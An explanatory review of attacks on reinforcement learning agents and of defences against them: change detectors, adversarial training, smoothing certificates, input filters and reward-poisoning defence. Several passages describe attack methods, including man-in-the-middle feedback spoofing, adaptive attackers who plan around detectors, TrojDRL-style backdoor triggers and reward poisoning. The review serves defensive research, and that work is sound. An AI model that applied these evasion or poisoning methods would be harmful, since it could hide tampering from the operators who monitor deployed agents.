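# Defences for reinforcement learning agents under attack, and how model-free and model-based attack detectors compare

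## What can an attacker change, and what does "model" mean in a detector?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and the agent gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. Engineers have applied the method to robots, driving and power grid management. The agent depends on the signals it exchanges with its environment, so anyone who can tamper with them can make a well-trained agent behave badly without altering its code. Defenders either train the agent to cope with tampering or build a detector that raises an alarm. Many detectors check whether the environment still behaves as it did before. Researchers call such a detector "model-based" if it represents that behaviour explicitly and "model-free" if it does not. They use both labels loosely, and some claims made for model-free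 detection depend on that looseness.

### A small decision problem

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formalised as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each move and a discount factor. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, test their detector on a small MDP. A walker stands on a line of eleven positions, numbered −5 to 5, and at each step tries to move left, stay put or move right. It lands on the intended position with probability 0.60, one position to either side of that with probability 0.15 each, and two positions to either side with probability 0.05 each. These probabilities make up the transition model, P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ given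 the current state s and action a. The walker earns 5 at the centre and one less for every position away from it, down to 0 at the two ends. Once it reaches either end, it stays there.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and here the sensible policy is to step towards the centre. How far ahead the agent looks depends on the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.4, the value in this example, a reward three steps off counts for about 6% of its face value. The Q-function, Q(s,a), puts a number on each choice: the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation,

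Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s′) + γ · max Q(s′,a′) ],

where r is the reward, the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Solving it for a walker at position 1 gives about 6.98 for a step towards the centre, 6.72 for staying and 6.26 for a step away.

An agent can learn these values without ever learning P. Rani and Franceschetti's walker uses Q-learning, which after every step moves Q(s,a) slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the state reached. The walker learns 33 values, one for each pair of position and action, while the full transition model has 33 rows of eleven probabilities.

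### Where an attacker can act

At each step the agent first observes the state. An observation attack falsifies this observation without changing the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and may drive into a wall if they are wrong. In the walk, an attacker could report position −1 whenever the agent stands at 1. The agent then steps right, as its policy prescribes for −1, and moves away from the centre. Such an attack does harm only if it changes the action the policy picks.

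An attacker can also change the action the agent sends. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies an attacker who replaces the agent's chosen action with another before it reaches the environment. The agent sees the resulting state but not the substituted action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a steering angle that reaches the vehicle with an error added. It also counts attacks on the environment itself, such as changing the speed of surrounding vehicles, which also change the result of the agent's action.

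Tampering with the reward matters chiefly while the agent is still learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) liken it to poisoning a supervised learner's training data in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. After training, the policy usually no longer uses rewards, so Schott and colleagues leave reward attacks out of their account of robustness. But if a detector still uses rewards after training, the defender still has to protect the reward channel.

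In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker controls both the feedback the agent receives and the real system. The attacker Rani and Franceschetti describe first eavesdrops to estimate the transition model, then sends the agent feedback generated from that estimate while steering the real system. The agent is then controlling a simulation, in which a walker hovers near the centre while the real one heads for the edge. A cruder attacker can record feedback from normal operation and play it back to the agent.

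The attacker may also have finished acting before deployment. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the attacker plants triggers in training episodes so that the trained policy misbehaves when a trigger appears. The defender cannot access the agent's parameters but can test the agent in a clean environment.

Surveys classify attacks differently. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) groups them by whether they target the state, action, reward or model. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the targets as the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers machine learning in general and also classifies attacks by the stage of the life cycle at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities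 and knowledge.

### What the attacker knows and may spend

Schott and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the agent's architecture, parameters and training data, and can therefore compute which small change to an observation would shift the policy most. A black-box attacker has to query the agent or watch what it does, but can still be effective. For example, the 2021 attack by Zhang and colleagues treats the victim as part of the environment and trains a second agent to mislead it, without access to the victim's gradients. Other papers use the terms differently. Russo and Proutiere's white-box attacker knows P and the policy, while in *PolicyGuard* the defender faces a black box.

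An attack can be white-box or black-box whether or not the attacker knows about the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and plans around it. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) models an attacker who assumes that the victim runs the best possible statistical test on everything it has observed and done, and who chooses each false observation based on that whole history. An attacker who knows every weight in the policy may still trigger a detector they don't know about, so a detector's good score against white-box attacks is weak evidence that it will catch adaptive ones.

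The budget limits how much the attacker may change. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues define it as a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show in place of s, for instance all readings within the sensor's normal error. For continuous observations, most authors cap the size of the perturbation, at each step or over a whole episode. Others limit how often the attacker may act. None of these budgets measures stealth. Russo and Proutiere object that a small perturbation may be easy to detect, because its visibility depends on the detector and on the dynamics of the process. If the walker always landed exactly where it aimed, for example, misreporting its position by one place would be a tiny change but easy to detect, because the reported move would be impossible.

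### Hardening or detecting

Hardening changes the policy so that it still performs tolerably under attack. The defender usually looks for the policy with the best return under the worst perturbation the attacker's budget allows. Detection leaves the policy unchanged and adds a detector that monitors for signs of tampering, so that an operator or a backup system can step in. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that hardening can work against small budgets but may fail against large ones, which require an alarm and a contingency plan.

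Russo and Proutiere reach a similar preference by a different argument. For action attacks, they derive an upper limit on the victim's loss that depends on how much the environment's response varies between actions, not on the victim's policy. They take this to suggest that a robust policy may not always exist, in which case detection is the better defence to work on. They admit that the limit may seem loose, so the argument is only suggestive.

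### An attack as a change in the perceived process

In the earlier example, the walker is at position 1 but the attacker reports −1. Suppose the attacker reports every other position truthfully and the agent steps right. From −1, that step should land on 0 with probability 0.60 and on 2 with probability only 0.05. But the walker actually starts from 1, so it lands on 2 with probability 0.60, and with probability 0.20 it lands on 3 or 4, which no step right from −1 can reach. The move between the reported positions therefore reveals the attack, even though each position is ordinary on its own.

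An action attack leaves the same kind of trace. According to Russo and Proutiere, the transition probability that the victim perceives is the true one averaged over the actions the attacker substitutes:

P_φ(s′|s,a) = Σ φ(ā|s,a) · P(s′|s,ā),

where φ(ā|s,a) is the probability that the attacker sends ā when the agent chose a. Suppose the walker at 1 orders a step left and the attacker turns it into a step right one time in ten. The probability of landing on 2 rises from 0.05 to 0.105, and an impossible landing, on 3 or 4, turns up about once in fifty tries. Where the environment's noise rules nothing out, there are no impossible landings to wait for, and the detector has to add up weak evidence over many steps, as the CUSUM test does.

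*Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024) treats attacks on observations, actions and rewards alike as a change in the MDP that generates the agent's experience. Before the attack, that MDP has transition function T and reward function R; under attack, it has T_δ and R_δ. Detection then means finding the step at which the MDP changed, with the null hypothesis that the latest transition still comes from the original one. In the paper's example, a deterministic 3×3 maze, the attacker misreports one cell as another from step 160 on. A detector that scored whole transitions (state, action, next state and reward) reacted to the attack, while one that scored single states did not.

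"Perceived MDP" is an approximation for observation attacks and a closer fit for attacks on the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that an observation attack turns the agent's MDP into a partially observable one, even if the attacker never changes method, because the current reading no longer determines the state. A reading of −1 may now mean −1 or 1. What happens next depends on the true value, which earlier readings help to identify.

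Change and attack are also not the same thing. A worn motor alters the transition probabilities P without any attacker, and a change test will still flag it. A man-in-the-middle attacker who estimates P exactly produces no change for a detector to find.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each transition a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked transitions that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean ones it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked transition scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate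 attacked and clean transitions perfectly.

A high AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold. The detector that Majadas and colleagues propose halts the agent at the first flagged transition. In mountain car, one of their test problems, episodes can last up to 200 steps. If the false positive rate were 1% and false alarms were independent, 87% of full-length episodes without an attack would end in a false alarm.

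For a system in operation, time is the more natural measure. Russo and Proutiere score a detector by its expected delay between the start of the attack and the alarm, in the worst case over starting times and histories, and require a minimum average time before a false alarm. Measuring delay also distinguishes between detectors with equal accuracy. A method that compares whole episodes can classify them well but report the attack only after the damage, so Majadas and colleagues reject such methods for detecting attacks during operation.

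### Known, learned or never estimated

A test for change needs a baseline. The defender may have the transition model, from a simulator or from the design of the system. For the walker, this model is the table of 33 rows. The test that Russo and Proutiere analyse uses the true transition probabilities as its baseline.

A defender without the table of transition probabilities can estimate it from attack-free experience. In a small problem, counting is enough. The online textbook ArtInt describes a learner that records how often action a in state s led to state s′ and turns the counts into probabilities. Video games need a more complex model. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) trains a neural network to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions, using recordings of trained agents forced to act at random 30% of the time. A learned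 model makes errors, which the detector has to distinguish from an attack.

A detector can also work without a transition model. Rani and Franceschetti check whether incoming rewards and states are consistent with the agent's Q-function. Majadas and colleagues group stored transitions into clusters and measure the distance from each new transition to the nearest cluster.

Papers that argue for model-free detection often don't distinguish a known model from a learned one. Rani and Franceschetti contrast their work with guarantees that assume a defender able to "know or estimate" the dynamics. Majadas and colleagues write that rival change detectors require "a priori knowledge" of transitions and rewards, which is rarely available in practice, although one of the rivals they describe builds up a library of models. The distinction affects how strong the argument for model-free detection is,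 because hardly anyone can write down P for a real robot, but a defender with enough clean transitions can estimate it, at least in a small problem. The clustering detector needs clean transitions too, and Majadas and colleagues collected about 25,000 for each environment. Their grid world has 100 cells and four actions, so they had an average of about 60 transitions for each cell and action, though a trained policy will have spread them unevenly.

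"Model-free" and "model-based" are also ambiguous because they can describe either the agent or the detector, and the two may differ. MIT's *Reinforcement learning*, a chapter of lecture notes, applies the terms to the agent, according to whether it explicitly learns the transitions and rewards on its way to a policy. In Rani and Franceschetti's work, neither the agent nor the detector has a model. In *Visual Foresight*, the frame predictor belongs to the detector and is trained only after the agents have finished training. Majadas and colleagues correctly call their detector model-free, since it never estimates P. In three of their four environments, it guards an agent trained by DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that has no transition model either. In the grid world, it guards a Dyna-Q agent, which learns a model of its environment in order to plan, so the defender already had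 a transition model available inside the agent.

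## How far can training and certificates protect a policy without detecting anything?

A hardened policy raises no alarm, so the attacker may keep falsifying observations for as long as the system runs. Most work on hardening changes how the policy learns, while a smaller part proves how much reward an attack of a given size can take away.

### Training on attacked observations

The oldest recipe, adversarial training, comes from image classification: attack the learner while it trains and let it adapt. A cheap attack for this purpose is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every component of the observation by the same small amount ε, each in the direction that most increases a loss J:

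s_adv = s + ε · sign(∇J).

The simplest form of training under attack works badly in reinforcement learning. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues tried it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an attacker who could move each normalised sensor reading by up to 0.075. An ordinary agent, trained with the common algorithm PPO, earned a reward of about 3,168 when undisturbed and 734 under the strongest of five attacks. An agent attacked during half of its training steps did much worse in both conditions, earning 174 and 42. In the group's 2021 experiments, a similar agent kept most of its undisturbed reward (2,755) but earned only 291 under attack, compared with 636 for the ordinary agent.

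*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the difficulty to perturbations compounding along a trajectory. A classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture it sees, but a robot that falls over then gathers experience only of lying on the ground. Attacks that are too strong therefore make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak teach it no real robustness. Wu and colleagues add in their 2025 survey that adversarial training takes a lot of computing, which limits its use where resources are scarce.

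### The state-adversarial MDP

To put the problem on firmer ground, Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial MDP in 2020. It is an ordinary MDP plus an observation attacker, who replaces the true state s with a report ŝ from the permitted set B(s). For a fixed policy π, the value under the strongest attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ) · Σ P(s′|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s′) + γ · V(s′) ].

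The attacker can choose only ŝ. Applying the equation repeatedly from any starting guess converges on the worst-case value, so a defender who knows P can calculate exactly how much a given policy could lose.

How much harm an attacker can do depends heavily on the size of B(s). If the attacker may misreport the walker's position by one place, every permitted report still sends the walker towards the centre when it is at position 2 or further out. The attacker can do harm only near the centre. For example, reporting 0 at position 1 makes the walker stay put. An attacker allowed two places can report −1 at position 1, which makes the walker step away from the centre.

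Finding the best policy against the strongest attacker is harder than evaluating a given policy against that attacker. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but under attack a random policy can do better. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the attacker swaps the reported states so that the normally optimal policy earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random ignores the reports and still earns something. In some state-adversarial MDPs, no policy that looks only at the current report is best in every state, because protecting one state lowers the value of another.

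They could still limit the loss. Their bound uses the total variation distance D_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If R is the largest reward in absolute size, then in every state

V_π(s) − V_attacked(s) ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R · max D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ),

where the maximum runs over all states and all permitted reports. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1 the constant is 182. An agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can never earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about 0.055. For a deterministic policy the distance is either 0 or 1. The bound then guarantees a policy whose action never changes under any permitted report, and nothing else.

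Its practical use is to show what training should reduce. PPO agents draw continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. With a fixed covariance Σ, the divergence depends only on how far the mean action μ moves, which gives the penalty

½ · Σ over visited states of max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

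The trainer adds this penalty to the usual objective. It accounts for the worst ŝ either by searching with noisy gradient steps or by calculating, layer by layer, limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any permitted input (a convex relaxation). For DQN, the penalty instead applies when some permitted report brings another action's Q-value close to or above that of the originally best action. In both cases, training replaces the theorem's maximum over all states with a sum over visited states, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the trained agent.

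The gains were uneven. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 state readings, reward under the strongest attack rose from 884 to 6,074, and reward without an attack also improved. On Hopper, reward under the strongest attack rose only from 734 to about 1,400. A year later, the same group trained a stronger attacker that reduced their hardened Walker2d agent's reward to 2,908, compared with 3,668 under the most damaging of the earlier attacks.

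### Training against a learned attacker: ATLA

Making a policy network smooth solves only part of the problem, because the agent's route can also leave it vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues show this in the 2021 paper with a small grid world whose agent stores its policy in a table, so no neural network can be at fault. An attacker who can report one of the four neighbouring cells as the agent's position still repeatedly steers it into a trap. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction with two paths home. Both are safe without interference, but one passes so close to a bomb that a very small deviation is fatal, and a smoothness penalty differs little between them.

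ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) addresses weaknesses in the policy's route. The trainer freezes the policy and trains an attacker to choose the false state reports, rewarding it with the negative of the policy's reward. The trainer then freezes the attacker, trains the policy on the attacker's reports, and repeats the cycle. Memory helps the policy because a single report no longer determines the state. On the grid, a solver for partially observable problems found a controller with eight memory states that almost cancelled the attack. Such solvers do not work on realistic problems, so ATLA uses an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

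The 2021 paper trains 21 agents for each set-up, attacks each agent in six ways and reports the one with median robustness. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the ordinary agent's reward under the worst attack was −660 because the attacker had made it run backwards. The smoothness penalty alone gave 3,028, ATLA with memory 2,485, and the two together 4,806. On Ant, which has 111 readings, ATLA reached 33 without memory and 716 with it, compared with 2,511 for the penalty alone and 3,765 for the combination. Training against a learned attacker therefore does not replace making the network smooth. The combination also lost less reward than the penalty alone when there was no attack. On HalfCheetah it kept 6,157 of the ordinary agent's 7,117, while the penalty alone kept about half.

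### Worst-case values and loss bounds: WocaR-RL and RADIAL-RL

ATLA's attacker needs its own experience in the environment, and Liang and colleagues put the price at twice the samples and computing. Learning a good attacker can even be harder than the original task, and a poorly trained one makes the policy look safer than it is. Their method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL), never trains an attacker. It learns a second, pessimistic Q-function,

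Q_w(s,a) = E[ r + γ · min Q_w(s′,a′) ],

where the minimum runs over the actions that some permitted false report could make the policy take in s′. To find those actions the method again limits the network's outputs layer by layer. The limits are loose and admit some actions that no report could cause, so the exact solution of the equation errs on the low side, which is the safe side. The transitions come from experience the agent has already collected.

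Training then rewards actions that score well on both Q-functions. WocaR-RL keeps a smoothness penalty but weights each state by the gap between its best and worst action values. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly matters. The method needed half as many training steps as ATLA on three of four robot tasks. When a learned attacker shifted pixel values by up to 3/255 in the Atari game BankHeist, WocaR-RL scored 754, agents trained with the 2020 smoothness penalty scored 489, and ordinary DQN scored 102.

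RADIAL-RL works on the loss function. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, mix the normal training loss with an adversarial one:

L = κ · L_normal + (1 − κ) · L_adv.

For DQN, RADIAL-RL calculates an interval for each action's Q-value that holds for every permitted perturbation. If the chosen action's interval lies entirely above the others, no permitted perturbation can change the choice. The loss term L_adv penalises overlap between two actions' intervals, multiplied by the difference between their Q-values, because confusing two equally good actions does no harm. PPO with continuous actions has no separate actions whose intervals could overlap, so RADIAL-RL instead minimises an upper bound on the perturbed loss.

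RADIAL-RL agents withstood larger perturbations than they were trained on. On RoadRunner, an agent trained at 1/255 and tested at 5/255 scored 23,820, while one trained with the 2020 smoothness penalty scored 3,350. That test used projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps and aims only to change the agent's action. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that such attacks sometimes raised the agent's reward, a sign that they are weak. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, a RADIAL-RL agent scored 1,176 on BankHeist under projected gradient descent and 508 under a learned attacker with the same perturbation budget.

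| Method | Where the worst case comes from | Extra experience | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty (2020) | Largest change of action within the budget | None | About 35 hours per Atari agent |
| ATLA | A second agent that learns to attack | Yes, for the attacker | About twice the samples and computing |
| WocaR-RL | A pessimistic Q-function and output limits | None | About 18 hours per Atari agent |
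| RADIAL-RL | Output limits for the network | None | About 17 hours per Atari agent |

All four methods require the defender to choose the budget in advance and retrain the policy in an environment or simulator, so an operator who buys a finished agent cannot use them. The budget also fixes the kind of perturbation as well as its size. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) altered brightness, contrast and rotation in Atari images, and found ordinary agents more robust to these changes than agents hardened with the smoothness penalty or RADIAL-RL. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that terms such as "certified defense" sound more convincing to non-experts than the methods deserve.

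The scores from 2020 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. A defence looked strong until someone trained a better attacker, and a score under known attacks can overstate a policy's worst-case reward but not understate it. *RoAd-RL* (2026) offers a common library and benchmark, which should at least make comparisons between defences fairer. Certificates are meant to remove the dependence on known attacks by proving a lower limit on the policy's reward.

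### Certificates from added noise

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses randomised smoothing to protect a policy. The agent adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation before passing it to the policy, and this noise tends to mask small changes an attacker makes to the observation.

For image classifiers the proof is simple, because attacked and clean inputs follow two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one shifted against the other. An agent's attacker can watch how the noise has turned out so far and choose the next perturbation accordingly, which breaks that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues prove that this freedom gains the attacker nothing in the worst case: no adaptive attacker can push the guarantee below the level set by one who spends the whole budget on a single coordinate of the first observation.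 Suppose the noisy agent reaches some chosen total reward with probability p when nobody attacks. Under any attack of total size B it still reaches that reward with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.99, the guarantee is 0.91 when B equals σ, 0.63 when B is twice σ and 0.25 when it is three times σ. Repeating the calculation for many reward levels gives a lower limit on the mean reward.

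The certificate's main advantage is that it covers the total reward for a whole episode, while earlier ones guaranteed each action separately. If an attack could change even one action, those earlier certificates could not guarantee the total. Yet one changed action may not affect the result. In Pong, for example, an agent may make a wrong move while the ball is far away and still win the point. For Pong and the pole-balancing task Cartpole, the mean reward guaranteed against any attacker within the budget was higher than the mean reward undefended agents earned under a practical attack.

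But B also covers the whole episode, because it is the square root of the summed squares of every perturbation at every step. A budget equal to σ, spread evenly over 200 steps, allows only 0.07σ per step. The Hopper attacks described above moved eleven readings by up to 0.075 at each step, which over 1,000 steps gives a B of up to nearly 8. A useful certificate against such attacks would need a σ of about 8, but normalised readings typically vary by only about 1, so that much noise would hide them. The certificates therefore cover much weaker attacks than those in the robot experiments.

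Estimating p requires repeated clean episodes, which in practice are run in a simulator. Even if every episode succeeds, it takes 299 to show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. At run time the method adds almost no computation, since the agent only draws one noise sample per step.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify Q-learning agents against an attacker who has a separate budget at each step. For single actions, CROP averages each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. If the two best averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are q₁ and q₂, no perturbation smaller than

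(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

can change the action. The walker's best two actions at position 1 have values of 6.98 and 6.72. If these were smoothed values on a scale from 0 to 8, the certified radius would be about 0.07σ. Adding more noise doesn't simply enlarge the radius, because it also pulls the averages together, so the best σ depends on the environment and the agent.

The averages are estimates, so CROP accounts for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true mean. Separating the walker's two values with 95% confidence for each would take about 5,700 noisy evaluations per decision.

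CROP certifies total reward in two ways. It can sample noisy episodes, which gives bounds on the expected reward or on a percentile of the reward, or it can search through all the action changes an attacker could cause, which gives a tighter bound. Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods. RADIAL-RL did best on the Atari game Freeway, but the ranking changed with the environment. In Pong, certifiable states appeared at regular intervals.

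*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lower bound on mean reward directly by optimisation, which gives a tighter bound than Kumar and colleagues' earlier method of building it up from reward thresholds. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) changes the training of deep Q-learning agents to enlarge their certified radii, and aims to raise certified return without reducing robustness. It covers only environments with discrete actions.

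*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the 2023 method to operators who dislike variable outcomes. The objective is roughly the mean return minus a multiple of its variance. Agents trained with some risk aversion generally had higher certified lower bounds than agents trained with none, especially under large attack budgets, even when the evaluation was risk-neutral. Past a certain point, more risk aversion lowered the bounds again because the policies became too cautious to earn much reward.

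The loss of clean performance remains a serious obstacle. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) smoothed several trained policies with σ = 0.10, and the success rate without any attack dropped to about 65% for all of them. The paper therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy and using the certificate to check how smooth that policy is. That may be a sensible engineering choice, but the certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, so the deployed agent has no guarantee.

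### Defences added at run time

Some defences act only when the agent chooses an action. CARRL, which Li and colleagues describe in their review, draws a region around each observation, calculates the lowest Q-value each action could have within that region, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. It needs the Q-network and a perturbation budget, but no retraining.

A newer approach, belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, uses history to narrow the region. The agent tracks all the states that its past reports and actions allow, and picks the action with the best worst case over that set. It also applies this pessimism while learning. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the two uses on a small grid world. Pessimistic learning targets added the smaller gain, and collecting attacked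 experience but learning from it in the ordinary way did about as well as standard Q-learning. This suggests that robustness comes mainly from the choice at test time, which requires a search at every step. The agent also needs some idea of which moves the environment allows in order to rule states out, so this kind of defence relies on much the same knowledge as a model-based detector.

The easiest option is to clean up the observation before the policy sees it. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, pass each observation through three filters in parallel and give the average of the outputs to an unchanged DQN driving policy. The first filter adds small random noise. The second is an autoencoder, a network trained on 5,000 samples to reconstruct normal observations. The third uses principal component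 analysis, which keeps only the main directions of variation.

On a simulated motorway, an FGSM attack cut the mean reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. Single filters raised the reward to about 7, while the ensemble raised it to 18.38 and cut the collision rate to 0.09. In an easier merging scenario, the ensemble almost restored normal driving, with a reward of 11.49 compared with 11.93 without an attack.

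These are large gains for a defence that needs no retraining, but the test was easy. Mohan and colleagues used only FGSM, and their attacker calculated its gradients on the policy alone, ignoring the filters. An adaptive attacker could calculate them through the filters, since the autoencoder and the principal components are differentiable and the random noise averages out. The noise filter also leaves the attacker's shift intact, so about a third of it reaches the policy even when the other two filters remove it completely. The experiments didn't include any of the hardened agents described above, so they don't show that an ensemble of filters works better than robust training.

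### When the attacker changes the action

All these defences deal with false observations. For action attacks, Russo and Proutiere base their preference for detection over hardening on this bound on the lost value:

|V_π(s) − V_attacked(s)| ≤ [ 2γR/(1−γ)² ] · max D_TV( P(·|s,a), P(·|s,ā) ),

where the maximum runs over all states and all pairs of ordered and substituted actions. The reasoning behind the constant is short. Future value never exceeds R/(1−γ) in size, so substituting one action can cost at most twice that amount times the distance between the two transition distributions. The loss starts with the next state, and summing the discounted losses over all later steps multiplies the figure by γ/(1−γ).

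The policy π does not appear on the right-hand side, which is why they suspect that there may be no robust policy to find.

The bound is too loose to support that conclusion. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the constant is 180, while an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 can earn at most 10 in total. The bound is therefore informative only if the transition distributions of any two actions differ by less than about 0.056. This cut-off is (1−γ)/(2γ) at any reward scale, so it falls to 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Actions worth choosing between usually differ by much more than that.

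In the walk, the transition distributions for a step left and a step right are 0.75 apart. With γ = 0.4 and R = 5, the bound on the loss is 8.33, which is also the highest return any agent could get, so the bound does not rule out any possible loss. The true worst case is much milder. If the attacker sends the walker outwards at every step, and a landing beyond either end counts as a landing on that end, the largest loss is at position 3, where the expected return falls from about 4.3 to 2.5.

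The argument is also incomplete, because an upper bound that does not depend on the policy only limits how much any policy can lose. Showing that all policies lose about equally would require a lower bound as well.

An unrestricted attacker can replace any action in any state, so the agent's choices need not affect where the system goes. In the walk, where reward depends only on position, every policy then earns the same reward and hardening cannot help. This changes if the attacker can act only occasionally, or can add only a small error to an action such as a steering angle. A car that keeps well away from the edge of the road tolerates such an error better than one that drives close to it. Researchers have trained agents to withstand small errors of this kind. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues cites two examples, and Liang and colleagues extend WocaR-RL to this case. How much hardening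 can protect against action attacks therefore depends on the attacker's limits, which are not part of Russo and Proutiere's bound.

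## What protects an agent whose training was tampered with?

The defences described so far assume that the attacker does not tamper with training. An attacker who does can teach the agent the wrong behaviour and may never need to touch the running system. Reward poisoning falsifies the rewards during training so that the policy the attacker wants looks best, and the agent then behaves badly all the time. A backdoor makes the agent behave badly only when a trigger appears. In TrojDRL, a 2020 attack, the trigger is a small patch of pixels. The attacker adds it to the screen in some training episodes and gives extra reward for a harmful action whenever the patch is visible. In two-player games, the trigger can be a sequence of moves by the opponent.

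### Calibrating on poisoned experience

Most detectors learn what is normal from recorded experience. If the attack was already under way during the recording, the detector learns to treat it as normal. In the earlier walker example, the attacker reports −1 whenever the walker stands at 1. If half of the visits recorded as −1 actually took place at 1, a step right from −1 seems to land on 2 with probability 0.325 instead of 0.05, and on 3 or 4 with probability 0.10 instead of 0. A detector that counts transitions would then accept impossible moves.

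In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a controller for mobile phone networks. Their defence keeps only the patterns of variation found in its calibration data. Against one of four attacks, it recovered 99.9% of the lost return when the calibration data was clean. It recovered nothing when a tenth of that data contained the attack, because it then treated the trigger as a pattern to keep. Contamination did no harm when the trigger lay wholly outside the normal patterns.

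A backdoor stays dormant where the attacker cannot present the trigger, so the defender can collect clean data from a backdoored agent in a closed test facility. For the same reason, good results in that facility don't show that the agent is safe.

### Working back from poisoned rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the attacker's own optimisation problem. The attacker replaces the true rewards R with poisoned rewards R̂ and wants to change as little as possible:

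minimise ‖R̂ − R‖₂ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε† for every other deterministic policy π.

Here π† is the target policy, ρ̂ is 1−γ times a policy's expected discounted return under the poisoned rewards, and ε† is the margin by which the target policy must outperform other policies.

An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible reveals information about the original ones. Suppose there is only one state, and the true rewards are 1 for action A and 0 for action B. The smallest change that makes B's reward exceed A's by 0.1 sets A to 0.45 and B to 0.55. A defender who knows the attacker's margin sees a gap of exactly 0.1 and can infer the direction of the tampering. The true rewards must be 0.45 + α for A and 0.55 − α for B, for some unknown α ≥ 0.

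The defender then picks the policy with the highest worst-case score across all rewards that fit this inference. An agent that chooses A with probability p truly earns 0.55 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1). If p is below ½, a large α can make these earnings arbitrarily low, so the best safe choice is p = ½, which guarantees 0.50. An undefended agent would choose B every time and truly earn 0.

With many states, the same reasoning gives a linear programme:

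maximise ⟨ψ, R̂⟩ subject to ⟨ψ_{s,a} − ψ†, ψ⟩ ≥ 0 for every tight pair (s,a).

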